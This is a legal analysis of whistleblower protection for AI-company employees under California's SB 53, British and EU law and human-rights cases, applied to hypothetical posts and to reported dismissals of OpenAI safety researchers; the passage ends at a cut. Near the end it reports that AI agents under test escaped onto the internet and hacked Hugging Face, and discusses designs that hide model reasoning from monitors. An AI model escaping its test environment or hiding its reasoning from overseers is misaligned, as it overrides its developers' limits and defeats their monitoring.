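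Their point about clarity is reasonable, and LawAI shares some of the concern from the employee's perspective. But the groups were wrong to suggest that Sarbanes-Oxley already protected reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. It protects such reports only if they also concern fraud or another violation the Act covers. A clear rule doesn't help employees much if it excludes the dangers that worry them.

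Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen the federal proposals before passing them. Unlike the business groups, they think whistleblower laws work best when tailored to a particular industry. LawAI's ideal law would cover all reasonable risks and everyone in a position to notice them, including people who only help with a government investigation. It would also require meaningful penalties and officials with enough expertise to act on a report.

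These proposals mostly concern what employees can report and what officials do next. Protecting public disclosure is harder to justify because a mistake is difficult to undo. If an employee misreads a test and tells the Attorney General, an expert can correct the mistake privately. If the employee publishes the result instead, the company may suffer for the employee's error, and a correct result could be even more harmful if it shows criminals what the model can do. California's expert group advised companies to tell the people who can fix a specific vulnerability about it before disclosing it widely.

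The argument for official channels is much weaker if officials can't act. A regulator may agree with an alarming report but have no power over a lawful model, leaving the public in danger. The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted that employees should normally use a confidential process first, but wanted protection for going public if it failed. A law could limit that protection to cases where an authority has had a fair chance to respond, and to the information people need to understand the danger. An employee might then be able to reveal that a model had failed a biological weapons test, but not the prompts that made it fail. None of the American laws in the table provides such protection for company employees.

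### Post C, published and reported

SB 53 would not protect post C, in which the hypothetical researcher publishes an internal test result suggesting a catastrophic risk. The researcher is probably a covered employee, and the result may be the kind of information the law protects, but the public isn't a permitted recipient. The company can still enforce its confidentiality agreement, because SB 53 overrides contracts only where they block protected reports. The researcher could argue that the Attorney General would see the post, but *Tides* suggests that a court would be unsympathetic. Section 1102.5 also requires a listed recipient, so it would not protect the post even if the result revealed a breach of SB 53, and the disclaimer doesn't change the analysis under either law.

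Suppose the researcher sends the result to the California Attorney General instead of publishing it. The employer is a frontier developer and the researcher tests models for dangerous capabilities, so the researcher should count as a covered employee even under a narrow definition. Protection then depends on whether the researcher has reasonable cause to believe that the result reveals a specific and substantial danger.

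The researcher should connect the result to one of the three kinds of incident in SB 53. "This model scored badly on a safety test" may be too vague. "In this test, the model gave expert-level help with releasing a pathogen, and the planned safeguards did not stop it" would be much stronger. The researcher should also explain why the danger could seriously harm more than 50 people in one incident, and admit any doubts about the test, since SB 53 doesn't require the researcher to be right.

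If the company has already released the model, the researcher should check its published risk summary. A large developer must summarise the results of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and it may have broken the law if it left out an alarming result. The researcher could then report both a danger and a suspected violation, and would have a better claim to the federal trade secret immunity, which depends on a suspected violation.

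The company could not lawfully fire the researcher for making this report or use the confidentiality agreement to prevent it. But if the researcher also published the result the same day, the company could say that it was punishing only the publication. SB 53 would not give the researcher a right to publish even if the Attorney General took no action for six months.

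## When do British and EU law protect going public?

In Britain and the European Union, the law may protect employees who go public about a danger if they reported it first and nothing was done. In an emergency, they may be protected even if they go public straight away. The conditions are stricter than for reporting to a manager or regulator. British law covers warnings about dangers to health or safety even if nobody has broken a rule, but EU law guarantees protection only for revealing breaches of EU law. A warning about a lawful but dangerous AI model may therefore not qualify under EU law.

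### What a British worker may disclose

The rules for England, Wales and Scotland are in *Employment Rights Act 1996, Part IVA* (1996). Under section 43B, a worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest. The worker must also reasonably believe that the information tends to show at least one of the following:

- a crime
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
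- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these

Sexual harassment joined the list in April 2026, according to Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026).

The problem may have already happened, be happening now or be likely to happen. It can also occur abroad or involve another country's law, so a researcher in London could disclose that a Californian parent company had broken SB 53. But a disclosure doesn't qualify if making it is a crime, which could exclude someone who reveals secrets from a classified government project.

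The conditions then depend on the recipient. Workers who tell their employer, or a lawyer while getting legal advice, need to prove nothing more. Those who tell a "prescribed person", usually a regulator, must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and within that body's remit. There are over 90 prescribed persons, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026), but none appears to specialise in frontier AI. An evaluator might have to choose between the Health and Safety Executive, which deals with risks to the public from people's work, and a member of Parliament.

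### Is a prediction about AI "information"?

Many AI warnings are opinions about the future, but section 43B protects only disclosures of information. In *Cavendish Munro v. Geduld* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal explained the difference using a hospital as an example. Saying that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks gives information, while saying that the hospital breaks health and safety rules only makes an allegation. The Court of Appeal later held in *Kilraine v. Wandsworth* (2018) that an allegation can also be a disclosure of information if it is factual and specific enough to tend to show one of the problems listed in section 43B.

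"AI could kill us all" would probably fail that test, but "Our model gave usable instructions for growing a pathogen in six of ten trials, and the release filter stopped only one" would probably pass. The researcher can add an opinion to the facts, such as what they think the trials imply for the next model.

The word "likely" creates another difficulty. In *Kraus v. Penson* (2003), a case about a future breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took it to mean more probable than not, and few researchers could say that about a catastrophe. But for health and safety, the Act requires only that someone is likely to be endangered. A researcher could reasonably argue that releasing a model with no working safeguard against bioweapons endangers people even if an attack remains improbable. That argument is much harder to make about a model that nobody has built.

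### Publishing under sections 43G and 43H

Section 43G can protect disclosures to anyone, including a newspaper's readers. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must meet one of these conditions:

1. They have already told their employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.
2. They reasonably believe that their employer will punish them if they tell either.
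3. No prescribed person covers the problem, and they reasonably believe that telling the employer would probably lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence.

Going public must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. An employment tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem is and whether it is continuing or likely to recur. It also considers what the employer or regulator did about any earlier report, whether the worker followed the employer's procedure, and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else.

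There is no fixed waiting period between raising a concern internally and going public. A researcher who spoke to a journalist the day after telling a manager would normally seem hasty, but less so if a launch was due the next day.

If the failure is "exceptionally serious", section 43H removes the three conditions. The worker still needs a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, can't act for personal gain and must behave reasonably, especially in choosing whom to tell. The tribunal decides for itself whether the failure was exceptionally serious, and the worker's belief that it was is not enough. A chatbot helping someone with a biological weapon should be serious enough. A chatbot that sometimes gives bad medical advice is a less clear case, and a worker who misjudges how serious the failure is could lose protection.

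If the disclosure qualifies, section 43J prevents the company from blocking it with a confidentiality agreement or a lifetime ban on criticism like Google DeepMind's.

### Britain's 2026 consultation

The government is considering whether this law suits AI. Government-commissioned research published in July 2025 found that people often saw terms such as "reasonable belief" and "public interest" as vague, according to Hill Dickinson's *Whistleblowing government backed research questions effectiveness of current whistleblowing framework*. In a consultation running from 12 October 2026 to 8 January 2027, the government asks, among other things, whether the list of wrongdoing covers the risks AI may pose to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026).

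The government may also drop the "substantially true" requirement for reports to prescribed persons and let workers take disclosures directly to trade unions. These changes would make it easier to use official channels and unions, but not to go to the press. The consultation has not yet changed the law, and Littler Mendelson expects a response in 2027 (*UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform*, 2026).

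### Article 15 of the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that member states must put into national law. It covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and concerned a breach within the Directive's scope. Under Article 15, those who go public must also meet one of these conditions:

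1. They reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting inside the company, and no appropriate action followed in time. An authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
3. They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or stand little chance of fixing the breach, perhaps because someone might destroy evidence or because the authority is itself involved.

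The first condition is stricter than its British equivalent. In Britain, an employee who has told only their employer can be protected when they go public, if publishing is then reasonable. In the EU, the employee must also report to an authority before publishing, even if the company has ignored them for a year, unless one of the other conditions applies. OpenAI's policy appendix for EU staff mentions only "an earlier report", so an employee relying on it could miss this step.

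The second condition could suit some AI dangers well. If a company is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, there is a risk of irreversible damage because nobody will be able to recall every copy. The condition suits slow dangers less well because the employee has time to go to an authority first.

People who meet the conditions are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No contract can waive this protection. The protection does not override the rules on classified information or excuse someone who committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the information. Article 15 does not affect national laws that protect people who go directly to the press.

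### Which AI risks break EU law?

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*) applies the Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. It doesn't protect reports of every danger involving AI.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The European Commission has endorsed a voluntary industry code of practice, which identifies four systemic risks that signatories must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

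The Act has large exceptions. It doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

| Concern | Breach of the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| A company released a highly capable model in the EU without assessing its systemic risks | Yes |
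| The company hid a serious incident involving that model from the authorities | Yes |
| A model still in development shows a dangerous ability in a test | Usually not by itself |
| An AI hiring tool has no proper human oversight | Not until December 2027 |
| A company supplies a system solely for military use | No |
| Companies are developing AI too fast | No |

The third row is less settled than the others. The Commission expects providers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, so an employee could argue that ignoring the test result was a breach. Under the Directive, conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules also counts as a breach. This might help an employee whose company runs every required test but chooses versions of the tests that it knows the model will pass.

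The first condition of Article 15 doesn't protect an employee who goes public about a danger that breaches no EU rule, even if an authority has failed to act on it.

### What changed in August 2026

The Commission said that legal protection against retaliation would cover reports about AI Act infringements only from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, amended dozens of the Act's articles but did not change Article 87 or that date.

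The amendments affect what employees can report. They postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, an employee who reports a failure to meet those rules is not reporting a breach of the Act, though other EU laws may apply. But since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, so employees can now report those.

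Some member states may be slow to extend their whistleblower laws to the AI Act, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. A delay could hurt employees, because they generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. They could argue that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which binds companies without any national law. That is a good argument, but courts have had little time to consider it.

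### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a company the Office supervises can use it to submit documents anonymously in any EU language, then answer questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and aims to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should report back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

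AIWI, which had helped draft policies for the channel, welcomed it in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) and noted that employees outside the EU could use it too. A researcher in San Francisco would get confidentiality and an expert reader, but no EU protection from dismissal.

The Office invites reports on activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust", a broader category than breaches of EU law. An employee could therefore make a report that the Office has invited and still have no protection under the Directive.

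The Directive also leaves unclear whether a report to an EU body meets Article 15's first condition for protecting someone who later goes public. It protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities, but the condition refers to the procedures and deadlines for national authorities. A court would probably accept a report to the AI Office, since the Office is often the only body with power over these models. A cautious employee could also send the same report to the national authority.

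### The human rights test

Employees whose warnings fall outside these statutes can still rely on freedom of expression. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds Britain and every EU member state and, unlike the First Amendment, sometimes requires governments and courts to protect employees from private employers.

Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse at a Berlin care home run by a company largely owned by the city, complained repeatedly to managers that there were too few staff to look after elderly patients. She then filed a criminal complaint for fraud, and the company dismissed her. German courts upheld the dismissal. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed after considering six questions:

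1. Could she have raised the problem effectively in a more discreet way?
2. Was the information in the public interest?
3. Was it authentic?
4. Did she act in good faith?
5. How much did the disclosure harm the employer?
6. How severe was the penalty?

The court treated going to the public as a last resort. It accepted that the allegations damaged the company's reputation and business, but gave more weight to the public's interest in the care of vulnerable people. It also thought dismissing Heinisch would frighten other care workers into silence.

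*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) is more useful to AI employees because the conduct disclosed was lawful. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents about multinational companies' tax arrangements. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The European court's Grand Chamber ruled for Halet by 12 votes to five, overturning an earlier decision by a smaller panel. It held that disclosing lawful but objectionable practices can be in the public interest, as can disclosing information that contributes to a serious public debate, though disclosures of illegal conduct carry more weight. It also accepted that Halet could go directly to the media, because the tax arrangements were PwC's normal business and complaining to managers would have achieved nothing.

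An AI researcher could make the same point about a danger that senior managers know about and have lawfully accepted. But the Grand Chamber also required courts to consider harm to other people and to the public, not just to the employer. Halet's documents did not help anyone commit a crime, but a test result that showed how to misuse a model could, and this would count against the researcher who disclosed it.

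The test is more useful for remedying an injustice than for predicting whether a post will be protected, because judges weigh the six questions together. It can also take years, since an employee normally has to exhaust the national courts before going to Strasbourg. Heinisch lost her job in 2005 and didn't win there until 2011.

### Higgs and personal posts

Some posts express a belief rather than reveal wrongdoing. In 2018, Kristie Higgs, a pastoral administrator at an English secondary school, shared Facebook posts that attacked teaching about same-sex marriage and gender fluidity. Her account was private and in her maiden name. After a parent complained, the school dismissed her, partly out of concern for its reputation.

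In *Higgs v. Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that British employers discriminate unlawfully if they dismiss people merely for expressing a legally protected religious or philosophical belief, even if the employer or its customers dislike it. Employers may act against an objectionable way of expressing the belief, but only if their response is proportionate.

The court thought dismissal was clearly disproportionate. Higgs had mostly shared other people's words. The school feared later damage to its reputation but had no evidence of any so far, and nobody would have taken the posts for the school's own views. There was also no sign that Higgs had let her beliefs affect how she treated pupils.

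A disclaimer that an employee's views are their own could therefore be useful evidence in Britain, where courts may have to decide whether a dismissal was proportionate. It would matter more to an AI researcher than to Higgs if the researcher's profile names the employer. But a disclaimer addresses only the risk that people will associate the employer with the employee's opinions, which Higgs's school could worry about. An AI company is more likely to worry that customers will believe its researcher and stop buying the product, which a disclaimer doesn't prevent.

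The researcher would first need a protected belief. In *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change and a moral duty to act on it could qualify, but that an opinion based on the information currently available could not. A deep conviction that humanity must not build machines it cannot control might qualify, though the view that a company launched a particular model too early almost certainly would not.

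### Posts B and C in London

If the hypothetical researcher moved to the employer's London office, Post B could count as a disclosure even though it criticises the latest launch using public facts. Under section 43L of the Employment Rights Act, a worker can "disclose" something by drawing it to the attention of people who already know it. The post would need to point to specific facts suggesting a danger, such as a failed safeguard in the company's own safety report, rather than simply call the launch reckless.

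To satisfy section 43G, the researcher should raise the same facts with the employer before posting. A tribunal would probably be more willing to find the post reasonable than one that revealed secrets. If post B doesn't qualify, a researcher with at least two years in the job could still claim ordinary unfair dismissal and argue that dismissal was too harsh a response to a clearly personal opinion. The two-year requirement is due to fall to six months in January 2027.

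Post C reveals an unpublished test result suggesting a catastrophic risk. It contains plenty of information, and section 43H might allow the researcher to publish without reporting first. The researcher would find it hardest to show that telling everyone was reasonable. A tribunal would ask why the researcher hadn't gone to a regulator, a member of Parliament or a responsible journalist. The researcher would have a much better case if the employer had dismissed an internal report, the launch was close, and the post described the danger without giving the prompts that produced it.

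### Posts B and C in Paris

If the researcher moves to Paris instead, post B loses most of its whistleblower protection. The Directive's introductory recitals exclude information that is already fully available to the public, so the Directive does not protect repeating published facts. The researcher would have to rely on French employment law and freedom of expression, where a disclaimer or moderate language might help.

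Protection for Post C depends on whether the result reveals a breach. If the company has released the model in the EU and ignored the result in its risk assessment, the researcher has good grounds to suspect a breach. They could report to the AI Office and the French authority, then publish if neither took appropriate action in time. They could publish immediately if they reasonably believed the breach might put the public in imminent or manifest danger. In either case, they should reveal only what is necessary to show the breach.

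If the company has followed the AI Act and the model is still dangerous, the Directive's minimum standards don't protect post C. French law might, because it also covers threats to the general interest that break no law, and since 2022 those threats have not had to be serious. French law still restricts when people can disclose such threats publicly, and a researcher in another member state may not have even this protection.

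## How is retaliation proved when the employer gives another reason?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for protected warnings, but an employer that does so is unlikely to admit it. An employer accused of retaliation will probably cite poor performance, a leak or a loss of trust, and sometimes that will be the true reason. The employee has to show what managers were thinking, mostly from records that the company holds. Many cases therefore depend on who has to prove what and how strong the proof must be.

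### California's two-step test

Wallen Lawson stocked PPG paint in Lowe's stores in Southern California. Lawson said a supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson refused and complained twice to PPG's ethics hotline. PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left the supervisor in charge of evaluating Lawson. Lawson had also been missing sales targets, and some months later PPG fired him for failing to meet the goals of an improvement plan.

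A federal judge rejected Lawson's claim under a three-step test that courts developed for discrimination cases. The employee presents facts that suggest retaliation, the employer offers a legitimate reason, and the employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one. Lawson lost at the third step because he did not have enough evidence that PPG's complaints about his performance were a pretext.

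Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, explained for a unanimous California Supreme Court why this was the wrong test for claims under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, legislators had written a different one into section 1102.6, which FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* (2026) reproduces:

1. The employee must show that the protected report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal.
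2. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons".

A contributing factor doesn't have to be the main one. Lawson could have been a poor salesman and still have a good claim if the hotline complaints also influenced PPG's decision. The older test assumes that an employer has one true reason, and Kruger pointed out that it works badly when there are several. PPG objected that too many weak claims would go to trial. The court replied that employers could still win before trial by proving the second step, and that PPG should take any complaint about the standard to the legislature.

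At the second step, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed the employee "anyway at that time", under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a model jury instruction. Proving that it had a good reason is not enough, because it might not have acted on that reason. SB 53 applies the same two steps to covered employees who report catastrophic risks.

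Employees no longer have to prove pretext under these laws, but evidence of it still helps them. Jurors may become suspicious if a company keeps changing its explanation, skips its usual procedures or has not punished others for the same conduct.

### The federal tests

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports of shareholder fraud, has almost the same two steps. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court made the first step easier for employees. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his reports were independent. He complained that colleagues on the trading side were pressing him to slant them, and UBS later fired him. A jury awarded Murray $903,300, according to Miller Nash, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because the jurors had not been told that he had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected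 that requirement and sent the case back, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*.

The ruling helps employees whose managers meant well. Employment Law Worldview explains that even if UBS had believed Murray would be happier in a job without certification duties, it would not have mattered, because his complaint would still have contributed to the decision. Suppose an evaluator at a publicly traded AI company reports that the company has misled investors about its safety tests, and a sympathetic manager moves the evaluator to a less stressful job with lower pay. The evaluator could probably pass the first step under Sarbanes-Oxley. The result under California law is less certain, because Kruger accepted, two years before *Murray*, that section 1102.6 requires retaliatory intent.

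For employees who act together over their working conditions, the National Labor Relations Board uses a test from its 1980 *Wright Line* decision. The Board's general counsel must show that the protected activity was a motivating factor in the dismissal, usually by proving that the employer knew about the activity and was hostile to it. The employer can then escape liability by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. It only has to show that this is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than employers face in California or under Sarbanes-Oxley. The defence fails if the Board finds that the employer's reason was false or that the employer didn't rely on it.

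None of these tests is needed when the employer openly says it fired someone for a post. The dispute is then about whether the law protects the post.

### When the employee really did break a confidentiality rule

A real breach of confidentiality gives the employer a strong defence, but the employee can still win. If an earlier protected report contributed to the dismissal, a California employer has to prove that it would have fired the employee for the breach alone. The best evidence is likely to be how it treated other employees who leaked information. Having dismissed everyone who leaked a comparable document would support its defence, but if it gave only a warning to an engineer who leaked a product launch, it will have trouble explaining why it fired a safety researcher.

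The breach must also be independent of the report. If a covered employee sends the California Attorney General an unpublished test result in a protected report under SB 53, the company can't cite "disclosing confidential information" as a separate reason for firing the employee. It could if the employee had also sent the result to a competitor.

Courts generally consider what managers believed when they made the decision, so an employee who leaked nothing can lose if the company sincerely believed they had and would have fired anyone it suspected of leaking. A breach that the company discovers after the dismissal can't have been the reason for it, but may reduce the employee's compensation.

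### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. OpenAI agreed to let METR, the outside evaluator, examine what had happened, and Tomek Korbak became METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help interpret the agents' logs.

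Mikita Balesni was also in touch with Greenblatt, about a different problem. Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, which lets people check it for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models with designs that hide this reasoning, and Greenblatt had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from his own version before sharing it. He had also discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

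Jasmine Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on arguments that its systems are safe, signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI started a leak investigation within weeks. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, describes what followed. Security staff called in Korbak, Wang, Balesni and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired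 them. The first press report appeared on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source for The Information's story and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

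OpenAI replied the next day in a public statement, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). It said that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. It denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

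### What is documented and what is disputed

The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
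| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He shared no company secrets and had permission to talk | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI had failed to remove old access; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

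Nobody disputes that OpenAI investigated and dismissed all three, or that their work involved outside safety groups. Korbak acknowledges using Signal with Greenblatt, and calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. The dispute is over whether any of them shared or mishandled confidential information, whether they had permission for what they did, and whether the alleged conduct was why OpenAI fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and Korbak says it gave him no written reasons.

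In court, the researchers could point to the lack of written reasons and to OpenAI's comment about Wang, which is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given. They could also quote OpenAI's statement that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and ask why it did not forgive theirs. OpenAI could reply that it was looking for the source of a leak, not for critics, and that it had supported the researchers' work for months. Its investigation file may contain much stronger evidence than the company has made public.

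The leak investigation doesn't settle the company's motive, because an investigation into contact with outside safety groups will mostly find people who work on safety, whether or not the company wants to get rid of them. The messages have disappeared, so the company can't quote them, and the researchers can't use them to show that they kept its secrets.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three dismissed researchers had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and why the conduct justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. None of the researchers appears to have sued.

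In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, so it is not a retaliation claim on the researchers' behalf.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

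### Which of their communications might the law cover?

The researchers' internal warnings have the best chance of protection. Korbak says he told colleagues that METR might not get enough access, and all three say they raised concerns about designs that would be harder to monitor. Section 1102.5 could cover these warnings if the right people inside OpenAI received them and the researchers reasonably suspected a violation of law. The Attorney General's lawsuit makes it easier to argue that OpenAI's handling of its agents was illegal, but a court would consider what the researchers suspected before OpenAI dismissed them.

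If these employees were covered by SB 53, it could also protect their internal warnings about a danger that breaks no law, as long as the warnings were specific enough. OpenAI could argue that "We are losing the ability to monitor our models" is too general, even though the concern is serious. A warning that a particular model had escaped its controls and could cause a deadly cyberattack would be much more likely to qualify.

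The conversations with METR and Greenblatt are harder to protect, because neither is a manager, a colleague or a public authority. OpenAI's permission would not make METR a listed recipient, but it would still be evidence of OpenAI's motive, since a company that approved a conversation will struggle to call it misconduct.

All three had also expressed alarm in public, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. OpenAI has not cited these posts as a reason for firing them. If the posts did play a part, the whistleblower laws would not help, because the posts were addressed to the public. But California's political activity laws might cover the petition about slowing AI development, because it asked the government to act.

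Their October letter can't have caused a dismissal that had already happened. But current employees who together repeat its request for clear rules on working with outsiders would have a reasonable claim under Section 7.

OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* not to retaliate. If the researchers can use *Guz* to show that this promise was binding, it may be as useful to them as any of these laws.

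### Other departures from OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, which thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discussed. He said the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that it fired him, rather than warning him, because he had taken a memo about weak security to the board. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

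If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the memo was at least a contributing factor, and OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired him over the document alone. But section 1102.5 would have protected the memo only if he reasonably believed that the weak security broke the law, and SB 53 did not yet exist.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president for product policy who had opposed plans to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company cited sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation absolutely false, and OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. A court would have to examine the discrimination complaint before it could conclude much about OpenAI's motive. Opposing a lawful product feature is also not necessarily a protected report.

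The reason for Benjamin De Kraker's departure from xAI in February 2025 was not hidden. He had posted a ranking of AI models for coding, labelled as his opinion, that placed xAI's unreleased Grok 3 below some competitors. He said that xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and that he resigned instead. The burden-shifting tests would have helped him little, because his problem was finding a law that protects an opinion about coding ability.

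Devin Kim, another former xAI engineer, did sue xAI and its parent company SpaceX in June 2026, claiming that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba had fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns about the chatbot Grok. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reported that, according to the lawsuit, Ba fired Kim just before he was due to present his safety findings. Neither company had commented at the time.

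Kim's lawyers connected the danger to lawbreaking. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* quotes their claim that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". That wording suits section 1102.5, though xAI could reply that Kim was predicting violations rather than reporting any. Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented figures to avoid an audit under European Union rules. The allegation may show what Ba was willing to do, but section 1102.5 covers only federal, state and local law.

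Kim also says that Elon Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions to do it. If so, Kim was defending the company's official position against his supervisor. That might impress a jury, but xAI could use the same fact to argue that its leadership had no reason to punish him.

### Do these cases frighten other employees?

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. That is plausible, because employees can be frightened without knowing whether OpenAI was right, and they may become more cautious if they can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals. A clear public explanation might have reassured some of them, but it could have exposed private or confidential information and given the researchers grounds to sue for defamation.

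The evidence is still limited. Korbak was repeating what others had told him, and he has an obvious interest in the dispute. thezvi noted that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals, which could mean that they were afraid to or that they didn't know what happened.

The cases also can't show how likely an employee is to lose their job for speaking up, because they became known when the people involved went public or talked to reporters. Someone who raised a concern and was promoted, or who accepted severance pay and left quietly, is unlikely to make the news. Most of the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the petition presumably kept their jobs. Korbak himself had once posted that he was very happy to be allowed to express his unhappiness with OpenAI.

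A better study would compare what happened to everyone who raised a safety concern at several companies with what happened to similar colleagues who did not. AI companies have the records to make this comparison. Anonymous surveys before and after a well-known dismissal could show whether employees had become less willing to report problems, and outside assessors working inside the companies could run the surveys.

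### A report on Monday and a post a week later

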